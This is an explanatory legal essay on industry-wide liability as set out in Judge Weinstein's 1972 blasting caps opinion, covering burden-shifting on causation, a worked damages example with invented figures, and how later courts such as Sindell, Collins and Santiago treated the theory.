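Judge Weinstein compared the industry to a group of polluters to explain why a court might treat it as a unit. If many factories discharge waste into one river, examining any one of them may reveal little about the damage, and the only feasible way to anticipate and prevent it may be to consider them all together. The comparison is imperfect because waste from several factories mixes in the water, whereas a single maker's cap injured each child, and that maker could in principle have labelled it alone. He acknowledged that the individual manufacturer is often best placed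 to take precautions, but the allegations in this case suggested to him that the industry and its association were.

He wrote that these requirements applied especially to industries with few members. What would be fair and feasible for "five or ten producers" might be clearly unreasonable for thousands of small ones. These numbers were only an illustration, though people sometimes treat them as a legal maximum. He did not say how he would treat an industry of 20 or 50 companies.

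Two reasons for preferring a small industry are fairly clear. Ten companies can meet, compare accident reports and settle on a label. In an industry of thousands, a small producer may not know that the reports exist and will have little influence over the others. Ten companies may also find it easier to divide the damages among themselves. On this point Weinstein drew on a California decision against Ford and one of its dealers, in which the court thought joint liability fair partly because the two could adjust the cost between them as they continued to do business. Competitors do not normally have such a relationship, so someone would have to arrange for them to share the cost, perhaps through their association's dues or insurance.

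Later courts have usually combined these points into one "enterprise liability" test. A typical version requires that there be a small number of makers, that they jointly knew of the risk and had the joint capacity to reduce it, and that they delegated responsibility for safety to a trade association. The combined test makes the theory easier to state but omits two distinctions.

First, size and joint capacity were part of an argument about where to place costs, not part of the definition of an agreement. If 40 companies explicitly agree to leave off a warning, they are acting in concert just as two racers are, and a plaintiff should not lose that claim because 40 is too many for enterprise liability. Second, the combined test makes a trade association a requirement, when it was only useful evidence before. Under the original reasoning, companies that made the decision by telephone could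 have joint control without an association.

Weinstein is partly responsible for the confusion. He never said plainly whether a plaintiff had to satisfy all three headings or could succeed on joint control alone, and he put the requirements of awareness and capacity in the middle of the discussion without saying how they related to the three routes.

### What to find out about a trade association

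The judge also listed facts that the parties would have to explore, both to decide whether joint control existed and to choose a remedy if it did:

- how many members the association had, and which companies they were
- its announced aims on safety, and its actual ones
- how it made decisions about safety
- how it gathered information about accidents
- what its safety programme consisted of, and how the association and its members carried it out
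- anything else that it or its members did about safety in the period, such as lobbying.

The list distinguishes how an association describes itself publicly from how it works. An association may say it promotes safety while leaving every design decision to its members, or it may call its standards voluntary when no member would dare ignore them. How it makes decisions is probably the most important item, because it shows who chose a practice. Members' committees controlled the IME's policy, which supports treating its decisions as those of its members, or at least of those whose representatives took part.

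A responsible industry ought to do several of the things on the list. An association that collects accident reports creates evidence of joint awareness, and one that runs a safety programme creates evidence of joint capacity. Weinstein wrote that joint liability would not be a "punishment" for setting up industry-wide institutions, and that courts review an industry's safety decisions whether or not it is organised. That is true when the question is whether a company was negligent, but joint control is plainly easier to prove against an organised industry.

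### A test assembled from many states

Weinstein admitted that assuming a single national tort law was a "gross first approach", but justified it by pointing to a growing consensus among the states.

The assumption affected the test as well as the choice of law, because he built the test from the decisions of many states. The horse race and powder magazine cases came from New York, and the cracked houses case came from California. Other precedents on joint liability came from Arkansas, Delaware, Michigan, North Carolina, Oregon and Virginia. He cited no case in which a state court had combined these precedents to make competing manufacturers pay for harm caused by one another's products.

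The consensus was also incomplete. By his own count, only seven of the ten states where the *Chance* children were injured had adopted strict liability for manufacturers or its equivalent, an idea much better established than joint control by an industry. A plaintiff who wants to use the test in a particular state must therefore show that the state's own law accepts each part of it. This should be easiest where there was an explicit agreement, because concert of action is an old and widely accepted doctrine, and hardest where there was an industry-wide standard but no agreement.

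### Pleading a tacit agreement since 2007

The 1972 ruling also depended on the lenient "no set of facts" test for complaints, which came from the Supreme Court's 1957 decision in *Conley v. Gibson*. In the companion *Hall* case, Weinstein thought the makers' motions might have merit, but he denied them in February 1971 so that the lawyers could first gather evidence. He considered them again after extensive discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.

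Justice Souter (2007), in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, wrote that courts should no longer use the "no set of facts" test. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued the four large regional telephone companies under section 1 of the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had conspired to obstruct new competitors and to stay out of each other's territories. But the subscribers inferred the conspiracy from the companies' similar behavior, and their complaint mentioned no particular time, place or person.

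The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. Souter reasoned that parallel behaviour is just as consistent with companies separately reaching the same conclusion about their own interests as it is with an agreement. A complaint must therefore contain enough facts to suggest that an agreement came before the behaviour. He was particularly concerned about the cost of discovery, which can be so high in a large conspiracy case that defendants will settle a weak claim to avoid it.

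*Twombly* was an antitrust case, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 2009 that its plausibility standard applies to all civil cases in federal court. Some state courts still apply a more lenient standard. In federal court, the change probably does the most harm to plaintiffs who rely on tacit agreement. Weinstein had borrowed that way of proving joint control partly from antitrust scholarship, and it has the weakness that Souter identified, which is that the same conduct can occur without any agreement. If five makers sell caps without warnings, they may have an understanding, or each may be saving money on its own.

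A plaintiff would need to add facts that independent choice does not easily explain. Both sides in *Twombly* agreed that it would be enough, for example, if several competitors made complex and unprecedented changes to their prices at the same moment for no other apparent reason. The equivalent for blasting caps might be five makers all removing an existing warning in the same month, which would be much more suspicious than five makers never having printed one. Showing that the makers belonged to the same trade association would not be enough. Souter rejected that idea in a footnote, remarking that Adam Smith's pinmaker should not have to defend against a conspiracy claim just because he belonged to the same guild as a competitor who charged the same price.

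The *Chance* complaint might still survive a motion to dismiss today, because it alleged that the companies jointly decided against labelling, not only that they behaved in parallel. A federal judge might also want to know roughly when they made that decision and who took part. Evidence of a congressional delegation may be public, but committee minutes are usually in the association's files, and a plaintiff normally has no right to see them until the court has denied the motion.

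An industry-wide standard is easier to plead because the plaintiff does not have to allege an agreement. It may be enough to describe the standard, show that each defendant followed it and explain why it was too low. Much of that information may be public. The stricter pleading rule therefore pushes plaintiffs who have no inside documents towards relying on an industry-wide standard, which is the route with the least legal support.

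## How the burden of proving causation shifts to the manufacturers

Proving that the makers had jointly controlled the risk would not show whose cap had injured which child, so the *Chance* children relied on section 433B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes the Restatements, which bind nobody until a court adopts them. Section 433B has two rules that shift the burden of proving causation to defendants, and Weinstein used both.

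### Combined harm and alternative causes

Subsection (2) applies when several wrongdoers have contributed to the same harm. A defendant that wants to pay for only part of the harm must prove how much it caused. The rule comes mainly from cases about several polluters of one stream. In a 1952 Texas decision that Weinstein quotes, the court held that when nobody can divide the damage with reasonable certainty, each polluter is liable for all of it.

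Subsection (3) is the alternative liability rule from *Summers v. Tice*, the quail hunting case, under which each wrongdoer must prove that it did not cause the harm.

A single maker's cap injured each child, so Weinstein could apply subsection (2) only by considering the makers' conduct before the injuries. The children alleged that this conduct had combined when the makers decided how to design and label their caps. Weinstein accepted this argument only as a "corollary" to the children's claim that the makers had acted in concert or as a joint enterprise. If the children failed to prove that claim, they would have to rely on subsection (3), which covers defendants who acted independently.

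The choice of subsection matters to a manufacturer that can prove it did not make the cap. If five companies agreed to leave off a warning, each is responsible for the resulting harm, just as both racers are responsible for a collision. A company therefore gains little by proving that a rival made the cap. Under subsection (3), however, the same proof is a complete defence. Weinstein did not state this difference explicitly.

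### What the plaintiff must prove first

Before the burden moves, each child would have to prove, on the ordinary civil standard, that:

- each maker named in the suit breached a duty of care owed to the child
- one of those makers, though nobody knows which, made the cap
- the makers' breaches were similar and happened at roughly the same time.

This list omits joint control. Taken alone, it would let a child sue five companies that had never cooperated but had been careless in the same way, which is alternative liability on a larger scale. But earlier in the opinion, Weinstein mentions joint control and the burden shift together, and lawyers usually understand the theory to require both.

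The manufacturers objected that in the hunting cases the careless shot and the injury were moments apart, whereas a manufacturer might have sold a cap long before a child found it. Weinstein answered that the defendants' acts had to be close in time to one another, not to the injury, and cited a 1957 Quebec case about merchants who had sold cartridges to boys. Companies that sold similar unlabelled caps during the same years would meet this condition.

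The burden shift also covers only part of causation. Under subsection (3), the plaintiff must first prove that some defendant's wrongful conduct caused the harm. In *Chance* the wrongful conduct was leaving off a warning, or making a cap too easy to set off, so a child would apparently still have to show that a warning might have prevented the accident. If a jury decided that a four-year-old who could not read would have played with a labelled cap anyway, the warning claim would fail against every maker.

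### Makers who were not sued

The makers suggested that the caps might have come from Canada or another foreign country, or from American firms that had since gone out of business. The children admitted that companies outside the lawsuit might have made some of the caps. The makers argued that this possibility broke the link between them and the injuries.

Weinstein held that the mere possibility of another source did not defeat the claim, because a civil plaintiff does not have to rule out every alternative. The children had to show only that each cap more likely than not came from one of the companies they had sued. Their claim would fail because of other makers only if those makers had produced at least half of the caps that could have caused the accident.

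Weinstein did not decide whether sales figures alone could prove that one of the defendants had probably made the cap. National sales are a rough guide at best, because one maker may have supplied most of the mines in a particular county, and a cap that a child found in 1957 may have lain there for years. But the children had sued what he described as substantially the entire industry, so they could probably have met the 50 percent threshold.

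### An example with invented figures

Suppose five makers, A to E, have 45, 20, 12, 8 and 5 percent of national sales, and foreign and defunct companies account for the other 10 percent. An unlabelled cap injures a child, the explosion destroys the casing, and the damages are $1 million. All five makers were careless in the same way and jointly controlled the risk, but they had no explicit agreement. The only evidence of who made the cap is the sales figures.

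Under the ordinary rule, the child loses against all five makers, because even A probably did not make the cap. Under industry-wide liability, the 90 percent chance that one of the five made it is enough to shift the burden, so each maker must prove that the cap was not its own.

E cannot escape liability by pointing to the 95 percent chance that someone else made the cap. If that were enough, A could point to the 55 percent chance that someone else made it, all five would escape, and the burden shift would achieve nothing. E needs evidence about this particular cap, for instance that the accident happened in Alabama and E sold only on the Pacific coast. If E has none, the child can collect the whole $1 million from it.

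E can then seek contribution from the other four. E pays $200,000 if the five divide the damages equally, or about $55,600 (5/90 of the total) if they divide them by sales. But if the other four are insolvent, E pays the full $1 million.

Now suppose that A has dissolved and left nobody to sue. The remaining four companies have 45 percent of sales, so the cap probably came from another company. The burden therefore doesn't shift, and the child recovers nothing from the four, even though all of them were careless.

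Market share liability avoids this sudden change. E pays $50,000 whether or not A is in court. The child receives $900,000 if A is in court and $450,000 if A is not, provided that the court accepts 45 percent as a substantial share of the market.

| | A to E sued (90% of sales) | B to E sued (45% of sales) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the burden shift under industry-wide liability? | Yes | No |
| Child recovers under industry-wide liability | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
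| E pays under industry-wide liability | About $55,600 to $1,000,000, depending on contributions | Nothing |
| Child recovers under market share liability | $900,000 | $450,000 |
| E pays under market share liability | $50,000 | $50,000 |

*In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Litigation* (Scheindlin, 2009) describes a harsher form of market share liability that some states use. The court first presumes that the defendants have equal shares adding up to 100 percent. A maker can prove that its real share was smaller, and the makers that cannot do so make up the difference. If A to D prove their shares and E has lost its sales records, E pays the remaining 15 percent, or $150,000. If A is gone and B, C and D prove their combined 40 percent, E pays the remaining 60 percent, or $600,000.

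The 50 percent threshold also creates a problem when a large maker clears itself. Suppose the child had sued only A and C, which together had 57 percent of sales, and A then proved that it had never sold caps in that state. C would have 12 of the remaining 55 percentage points, so the chance that it made the cap would be only 22 percent. The child should presumably lose against C as well, but Weinstein did not discuss this situation.

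An explicit agreement would probably solve the problem of the missing maker, since each party would be liable for the whole harm. If A to E had agreed to omit warnings, a 90 percent chance that the cap came from one of them ought to be enough, even with A gone. Weinstein's wording does not allow for this, because he required the cap to have come from a maker the child had sued.

### Paying for a competitor's product

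The obvious objection is that E probably had no part in making this cap. In a market share case that Scheindlin quotes, a California appeals court thought it unjust to let responsible parties escape liability while others paid for "a loss they did not create".

This does not average out over many cases, as it roughly would under market share liability. After 100 such accidents, the five makers would pay $100 million, although their caps had caused only about $90 million of the harm. If the companies in court had 51 percent of sales, they would pay $100 million for about $51 million of harm. With 49 percent, they would pay nothing, although they had caused almost as much harm.

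One reply is that someone has to bear the loss, and it is better for a careless company to bear it than a blameless child. The Supreme Court of Connecticut reasoned the same way in *Connecticut Interlocal Risk Management Agency v. Jackson* (2019). One night in 2012, three teenagers in an abandoned mill each smoked around five cigarettes and threw the lit butts onto the wooden floor. The mill burned down, along with a town sewage line in its basement, and nobody could tell whose cigarette had started the fire. The court held that each teenager would have to prove that his or her cigarettes had not caused it.

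The reply is convincing for three smokers, each with a substantial chance of having started the fire, but less so for E, whose chance is one in twenty. The Connecticut court, in explaining why the defendants' conduct must be similar and nearly simultaneous, quoted a New York decision's statement that it would be unreasonable to make defendants clear themselves unless the likelihood that any one of them caused the harm was "relatively high".

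The teenagers also argued that the burden should shift only if defendants know more than the plaintiff about what happened. The Supreme Court of Connecticut rejected this condition, partly because it might reward defendants for staying ignorant or silent. The burden shift gives a cap maker a reason to keep records of where and when it sold each type of cap, even though it cannot reconstruct a destroyed casing.

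Joint control provides another reply, which the Connecticut case did not need. If E's representative sat on a committee that rejected labels for everyone, E helped to put A's unlabelled caps on the market as well as its own, so it has a real connection to an injury from A's cap. If E followed a custom that larger companies had set, the connection is much weaker, because A would probably have sold the same caps whatever E did. E was still careless, but carelessness alone is a better reason for making it pay something than for making it pay the whole $1 million.

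### Sheiner's proposal

Naomi Sheiner, a Fordham law student, made the best-known attempt to refine the theory in *DES and a Proposed Theory of Enterprise Liability* (1978). DES, or diethylstilbestrol, was a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed from 1947 to 1971 to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers reported a link between the drug and a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Most of the daughters who sued could not identify the drug's manufacturer, and in some cases plaintiffs sued as many as 94 companies.

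Sheiner thought that Weinstein had lowered the threshold too far. In *Summers v. Tice*, one of the two defendants had certainly fired the shot, but Weinstein accepted a bare majority instead of certainty. Sheiner proposed to require "clear and convincing evidence" that one of the defendants had made the product, which is stricter than the usual civil standard. She suggested that the companies in court should have had about 75 to 80 percent of the market. In the invented example, a suit against all five makers would pass her test. A suit against A and C alone, with 57 percent, would meet Weinstein's threshold but not hers.

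Before the burden shifted, the plaintiff would also have to prove that:

- the plaintiff was not to blame for being unable to identify the maker, and the nature of the defendants' conduct was the reason
- all the defendants made similar products with the same defect, and the defect caused the injury
- the defendants owed a duty to people in the plaintiff's position, and each had acted wrongfully under the ordinary rules of negligence, warranty or strict liability
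- the industry followed an inadequate common standard of safety.

She described the makers as adhering to the dangerous standard "concertedly", but she required only parallel behaviour, not an agreement. In her view, each company that follows a bad standard helps to keep it going, and so contributes to every injury that results. She admitted that this argument was too weak to justify liability by itself, and relied on it only together with the high probability that one of the defendants had made the product. Even then, the argument is open to the same doubt about small companies such as E.

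Sheiner also found a flaw in Weinstein's reasoning about explicit agreements. If the makers had agreed to leave off the warnings, each was already a cause of every injury that followed, and the children did not need the burden to shift. She thought he had mixed concert of action with alternative liability without working out how either established causation. This criticism seems right, and it explains why his opinion leaves unclear whether joint control is a condition for the burden shift or an alternative to it.

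She was more precise than Weinstein about how a maker could get out of the case. She would accept only evidence unrelated to market share. If a plaintiff's mother had taken red pills in Milwaukee in 1955, a company could leave the case by showing that it sold no pills there that year, or only pills of another colour. A company with 2 percent of sales could not leave by showing that another had 75 percent.

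Sheiner kept joint and several liability but wanted the companies to divide the damages among themselves by market share. E would then owe about $55,600 after contributions, instead of $200,000 under an equal division, the more common method at the time. E benefits only if the other companies can pay their shares. The *Fordham Law Review* republished her comment in 2014 and counted more than 100 cases that had cited it, including *Sindell*.

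### The Third Restatement

The American Law Institute later rewrote the rule as section 28(b) of its third Restatement. In a late draft, *Restatement of the Law Torts* (2005), the burden shifts when the plaintiff "sues all of multiple actors" and proves that each of them wrongfully exposed the plaintiff to a risk of physical harm and that one or more of them caused the harm. The burden shifts only if the plaintiff cannot reasonably be expected to prove which of them caused it.

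The word "all" is a serious obstacle for a plaintiff relying on Weinstein's theory. Under the old subsection (3), the plaintiff had to prove that one of the defendants caused the harm, and Weinstein could reasonably treat this as a matter of ordinary civil proof. Sheiner pointed out that the old commentary even acknowledged that future cases might require some relaxation of the rule that every wrongdoer must be in court. Under the new wording, the child's claim against A to E could fail because the foreign and defunct companies made 10 percent of sales.

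Many courts had already reached that position under the old wording. The Supreme Court of Connecticut listed the presence of every possible wrongdoer in court as a condition of the second Restatement's rule, and described the final version of the third, published in 2010, as "materially identical". Unless everyone who might have caused the harm is in court, the jury cannot rule out that someone else did. Weinstein's 50 percent threshold is therefore inconsistent with both Restatements as the Connecticut court reads them.

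The requirement that each defendant exposed the plaintiff to a risk could also change who has to prove where the caps were sold. If E sold only on the Pacific coast, it never endangered a child in Alabama. Under Weinstein's approach E would have to prove where it sold its caps, but under section 28(b) the child may have to prove that E's caps were available nearby before the burden of proving causation shifts.

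The Connecticut court found that nearly every state to consider alternative liability had accepted some version of it. The main exception was Oregon, whose highest court decided in a 1988 drug case that such a large change to the law of causation was a matter for the legislature. But a plaintiff suing an industry would have more trouble persuading a court to apply the rule if some of the manufacturers were not defendants.

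The third Restatement also keeps the principle behind subsection (2), that whoever wants to divide the damages must prove how to divide them. But this does not necessarily lead to joint and several liability. In the case before Scheindlin, New York City sued Exxon over wells polluted by a gasoline additive from several suppliers. Exxon had to prove its share, but it needed only a reasonable basis for the figure and would not have to pay the other suppliers' shares. Scheindlin relied on the commentary to subsection (2), according to which courts had imposed full liability on this ground alone only on small groups, "such as two or three". She had earlier treated ten equal contributors as too many. By that standard, even the small industries Weinstein had in mind might be too large for full liability unless the plaintiff could prove an agreement.

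Some states have also replaced joint and several liability with separate shares. In Connecticut, the three teenagers would divide the damages equally if none could clear themselves, and none would have to cover another's share. If a court there accepted the blasting caps theory, E would owe $200,000, four times what it would pay under market share liability. If A could not pay its share, the child would bear that loss.

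## How later courts and legislatures treated the theory

### The California decision on DES

The California Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* did more than any other ruling to limit industry-wide liability. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a malignant bladder tumour, which surgeons removed, and she needed constant monitoring for other abnormal growths. She sued 11 drug companies on behalf of herself and other women in California, but could not identify which company had made the drug her mother took. The trial court dismissed the case for that reason, and the appeal involved five of the companies.

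Sindell alleged that the companies had relied on one another's tests, copied one another's marketing and used a common formula. Mosk did not think this amounted to concert of action. Manufacturers routinely learn from others in their trade, and if that were enough, almost any of them could be liable for its whole industry's defective products. The common formula was even weaker evidence, because the law required makers to follow the formula in the official US drug compendium.

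He accepted that industry-wide liability might reach further, since a company could be liable under that theory simply for following its industry's safety standard. But he refused to apply it to DES, for three reasons:

- At least 200 companies had made DES, whereas six companies made up virtually the whole American blasting cap industry.
- Sindell had not alleged that the drug companies delegated any safety work to a trade association.
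- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) closely controlled how companies tested, made and marketed drugs, including the warnings on their labels. It would be unfair to make a company pay for a drug it had not supplied merely because it followed standards that the government had largely set.

Sindell also asserted that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90 percent of the DES on the market. Measured by sales, the DES industry may have been nearly as concentrated as the blasting cap industry, despite its 200 companies. If those six or seven companies had agreed to print a warning, most of the pills would have come with one. Mosk used the 90 percent figure later in the same opinion to show why market share liability would be fair, but he did not explain why industry-wide liability should depend on the number of companies instead of their sales.

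Mosk acknowledged that Sindell would have lost under the existing theories. Four of the seven justices therefore created market share liability, which limits each company's liability to roughly the harm its own pills caused. Several later courts adopted this milder way to help a plaintiff who could not name the maker.

Justice Richardson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the companies were no better able than Sindell to find out who had made the pills, so shifting the burden of proof to them would guarantee that plaintiffs won on causation. He pointed out that only five of about 200 makers were before the court, and that the majority had not said how large a "substantial" share of the market had to be. He also thought it unfair that plaintiffs with no proof of causation could choose among several wealthy companies, while someone who knows who injured her must hope that defendant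 can pay. He feared that drug companies would hold back useful medicines and that the idea would spread to other industries, and he wanted the legislature to decide.

Most of these objections apply more strongly to industry-wide liability, under which one company can owe all of the damages. The fear about other industries has mostly not come true, even for market share liability. In the quarter century after *Sindell*, courts applied that theory to products other than DES in only a handful of reported cases.

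### Too many companies to share control

Mary Morton, another woman whose mother had taken DES, lost for much the same reasons in *Morton v. Abbott Laboratories* (1982), decided by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Chief Judge Krentzman noted that at least 149 companies had made the drug and that they had not delegated responsibility for safety to a trade association. He wrote that if any body was responsible for safety in the drug industry, it was the FDA.

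*Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 1984) better explains why the number of companies matters. As many as 300 companies may have sold DES over 24 years, and at least 120 sold the 25-milligram pill in the two years when Therese Collins's mother took it. Companies kept entering and leaving the market, which made it hard to believe that they had controlled the risk together. A company that starts selling a drug ten years after its competitors settled their practices had no part in settling them. On this reasoning, industry-wide liability requires an industry to be stable as well as small.

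The Wisconsin court instead created a rule called risk contribution, which let Collins sue a single company that had sold the type of DES her mother took, and recover all her damages from it if it was the only defendant. If she sued several companies, a jury would divide the damages according to each one's responsibility. Among other things, the jury could consider who had tested the drug, who had helped to get it approved for use in pregnancy, and who "took the lead or merely followed the lead of others". Industry-wide liability does not divide damages this way, so a small company that merely copied its larger competitors is as liable to the plaintiff as they are.

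A year later, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin applied *Collins* to asbestos in *Lillge v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1985). The plaintiff alleged that the manufacturers had followed unsafe industry customs on warnings. Chief Judge Reynolds dismissed this claim before anyone had gathered evidence. In a very short opinion, he reasoned that joint control was a weak assumption because there were so many potential defendants. He did not discuss how many companies dominated the asbestos trade or whether they had ever made a decision together.

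### Sharing safety data

In the DES cases, courts also considered whether companies take on joint liability by pooling information. In 1940 several drug companies applied separately to the FDA for permission to sell DES for conditions unrelated to pregnancy, such as menopausal symptoms. The FDA told them to combine their clinical data in a single "master file". The companies formed a small committee to do so, and the FDA approved their applications in 1941. In 1947 they began applying independently to sell the drug for use in pregnancy.

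The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reasoned that the master file was not a wrongful joint act because the companies had assembled it at the FDA's request and it concerned uses of the drug that nobody said were dangerous. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin added that even if the companies had cooperated closely enough in 1941 to have an agreement, there was no basis for extending it to the applications of 1947 and 1948. Both courts asked whether the cooperation had anything to do with the decision that hurt the plaintiff.

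A New York appeals court reached a different conclusion on the same facts in *Bichler v. Eli Lilly & Co.* A jury had found in favour of a DES daughter who could not identify the drug's maker. The court upheld the verdict in 1981 because the companies' "conscious parallel conduct" could show a tacit agreement. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the New York court relied on the pooled data, a model package insert and the use of the same basic chemical formula. When Krentzman ruled, *Bichler* was the only DES case that had found companies liable for acting in concert. Krentzman declined to follow it because both the pooled data and the shared formula had innocent explanations.

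His view seems right on the facts. If assembling test results for a regulator were evidence of a conspiracy, a company would be safer keeping its results to itself. But *Bichler* shows that a jury may infer wrongdoing from cooperation that the companies considered routine, and that an appeals court may uphold the verdict.

### Regulation as a reason to refuse

Courts in California, Florida, Wisconsin and Hawaii all treated federal regulation as a reason not to apply the theory. This reasoning is sound, because companies do not share control over a label if a government agency dictates its wording and nobody may change it. The blasting cap makers had no such excuse for leaving warnings off the caps, since according to the children they had lobbied against a bill that would have required the warnings.

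The reason is much weaker if the agency only sets a minimum, because companies can still decide together to do no more than that. Mosk wrote that the government "suggested or compelled" the industry's standards, which treats two very different situations as one. He also did not address Sindell's allegation that the FDA had allowed companies to sell DES for preventing miscarriages only as an experimental drug with a warning, and that they had ignored both conditions. If that was true, the companies had not followed the government's standards. By 1952, the FDA also no longer classed DES as a new drug, so any manufacturer could produce it without testing it.

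The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made the point more cautiously. It thought the FDA's role made it less clear that each company had violated a safety standard. Both it and the California court said that obeying a regulator does not in itself excuse a company from liability. A company that met every FDA requirement can therefore still be negligent and have to pay for injuries from its own drug. The courts treated regulation only as a reason not to make a company pay for injuries from another company's drug.

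### Doubt about what caused the injury

Lead pigment resembled blasting caps more closely than DES did. Monica Santiago, born in 1972, grew up in a Boston house with layers of lead paint applied to its walls between 1917 and 1970. Doctors treated her for lead poisoning when she was a small child, and her experts blamed the poisoning for later problems with attention and motor skills. She sued five companies that, with their predecessors, had made almost all the white lead for American house paint in that period. The companies had also belonged to a trade association, the Lead Industries Association, and she had evidence that they used it between 1930 and 1945 to coordinate campaigns promoting lead paint and to counter public concern about poisoning.

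The industry in *Santiago v. Sherwin-Williams Co* (1992) was small and had an active association, and no court refused Santiago's claim on the ground that there were too many companies. Chief Judge Tauro of the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts rejected industry-wide liability because it was uncertain whether the defendants' product had injured her at all. She might have absorbed lead from the air, food, water or the heavily contaminated soil around her home. In the 1972 case, by contrast, nobody doubted that blasting caps had injured the children. Tauro thought Massachusetts would shift the burden of proof only when the facts clearly linked the injury to the risk.

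Santiago also claimed concert of action, alleging that the companies had implicitly agreed to promote the pigment without warning of its dangers. Tauro held that this claim failed too, because she could not identify any company whose pigment had harmed her. In his view, concert of action lets a plaintiff add a known wrongdoer's partners to the case but does not help her identify the wrongdoer. Several other courts, including those in *Morton* and *Collins*, have taken the same position.

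This requirement is a serious obstacle, because an explicit agreement is otherwise the best justification for making one company pay for another's product. It is also hard to defend when every possible maker joined the agreement, since the company that caused the harm must then be one of them. Tauro's position is easier to understand on the facts of Santiago, where several defendants had been out of the white lead business for much of the period. Some courts have been more lenient. In a 1988 case about combustible mattresses, a Kentucky appeals court held that plaintiffs relying on joint control of a risk need not identify the particular maker, although the plaintiffs in that case had identified one.

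On appeal, Santiago argued only market share liability and concert of action, so the First Circuit's *Santiago v. Sherwin Williams Company* (1993) did not rule on industry-wide liability. The appeals court gave a different reason for rejecting the claim about the trade association. Even if the campaigns were wrongful, there was no evidence that they had led anyone to put lead paint on the walls of this house, and the owner might have used it anyway.

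That reasoning could be a problem for almost any plaintiff who relies on joint conduct. The equivalent question in the blasting caps case was whether a warning might have prevented an accident involving one child and one blasting cap. It is much harder to show that an advertising campaign in the 1930s influenced an unknown painter.

### Makers missing from the lawsuit

Several claims failed because the plaintiff had not sued enough of the industry. Richard Cummins was hurt when a tyre and its multi-piece wheel rim exploded, but he could not identify the maker or even the exact product. His case reached the Superior Court of Pennsylvania as *Cummins v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co* (1985). According to the survey of earlier rulings in Tauro's opinion, the industry-wide claim failed because Cummins had not alleged that the 12 companies he sued made up the whole tyre rim parts industry.

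Tauro's survey includes two similar rulings. A federal court in Maryland refused the theory in 1989 because the plaintiff had not sued the entire industry. A federal court in Pennsylvania rejected an asbestos claim in 1986 because the plaintiff had not alleged that the defendants represented substantially all the makers from 1943 to 1945. Both courts required more than Weinstein, who had asked only for a probability above one half that one of the defendants made the item.

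The requirement makes sense if the theory depends on an industry acting as a unit, but it also means a plaintiff can lose for reasons that have nothing to do with her, such as a maker's bankruptcy. It is easiest to satisfy soon after an injury, in an industry with few companies that are all still in business and can be sued in an American court.

### Four makers of a clotting product

Hawaii's highest court came closer to accepting the theory than any other state's. The plaintiff in the case had haemophilia and used Factor VIII, a clotting protein that manufacturers extract from donated blood. He tested positive for HIV in 1986 and believed that contaminated Factor VIII from a US Army hospital had infected him in 1983 or 1984. By his account, the hospital bought from four manufacturers. He sued all four, alleging among other things that they had failed to screen donors properly and to warn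 patients, but he could not prove whose product had infected him. A federal appeals court asked the Hawaii court whether state law would let him recover damages anyway.

In the Supreme Court of Hawaii's *Smith v. Cutter Biological, Inc* (1991), Chief Justice Lum called industry-wide liability "somewhat persuasive" for this case and wrote that the court might have endorsed it but for two problems, one of which was regulation. Lum adopted the reasoning in *Sindell* that it was unfair to hold companies liable for following government standards, but in that discussion he did not identify any rule that stopped the four companies in this case from screening donors more strictly.

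The other problem was joint and several liability. Hawaii's legislature had abolished it for some injury claims from October 1991, the month before the decision. Lum thought it unfair to make one or two companies pay all the damages when others might escape liability, particularly when the plaintiff could not show who had harmed him. The court instead adopted market share liability, under which a company that could prove its share of national sales would pay no more than that share of the damages.

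Lum did reject one common argument against the theory. Washington's highest court had written in a 1984 DES case that the blasting caps ruling required much more industry-wide cooperation than the plaintiff alleged. Lum answered by quoting the passage in which Weinstein rejected the makers' demand for proof of rigid control.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the court's sympathy. The plaintiff had not argued for industry-wide liability in his opening brief, and his complaint did not allege that the makers could jointly reduce the risk. A better-prepared plaintiff might have avoided these omissions, but the objection to joint liability would have remained.

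Justice Moon agreed with the majority in rejecting the other theories, but dissented from its adoption of market share liability. He argued that the maker of a vial of Factor VIII could be traced, because each company's product had its own brand name, package colour and lot number. The majority thought it irrelevant that the plaintiff had not kept a log. Moon's objection would matter more under industry-wide liability, because Weinstein refused to extend that theory to plaintiffs who could name the maker.

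### Claims that went further

Tauro's survey names one decision that accepted the theory. In *Centrone v. C. Schmidt & Sons* (1982), a New York trial court recognised a claim based on enterprise liability. But seven years later, New York's highest court chose market share liability for DES cases.

The theory came up again in the litigation over MTBE, a gasoline additive that polluted wells in many states. Judge Scheindlin of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York considered enterprise liability as one of six ways to hold the suppliers collectively liable (*In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Products Liability Litigation*, 2005). According to a later opinion, *In re Methyl Tertiary Butyl*, Suffolk County, New York's claims survived the motion to dismiss because the allegations were sufficient for market share liability. The county therefore did not have to show that the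 suppliers had controlled the risk together.

There appears to be no reported case in which a court entered judgment after a trial on industry-wide liability itself. Three verdicts on related theories come closest, and two of them did not last:

- *Bichler* is the nearest in substance, because Eli Lilly had to pay for an injury from pills it may not have made, on evidence that companies had behaved alike. But the legal basis was concert of action. New York's highest court let the verdict stand in 1982, largely because of what Lilly had failed to object to at trial, and did not endorse the theory.
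- In *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, shooting victims and their relatives sued about 25 handgun makers before Weinstein for marketing guns carelessly. In 1999 a jury awarded damages against three of them, divided by market share. New York's highest court advised in 2001 that the makers owed the victims no such duty and that market share liability did not fit, partly because guns are not interchangeable. The federal appeals court then set the judgment aside.
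- In 2019 three men in Wisconsin who had eaten lead paint as children won $2 million each under the risk contribution rule. A federal appeals court overturned the judgment in 2021.

In *Thomas ex rel. Gramling v. Mallett* (2005), the Wisconsin Supreme Court extended the risk contribution theory from DES to white lead pigment. A lower court had refused to let the plaintiff proceed on either that theory or enterprise liability. A dissenting justice complained that the ruling made Wisconsin the only state to apply collective liability in lead paint cases of this kind.

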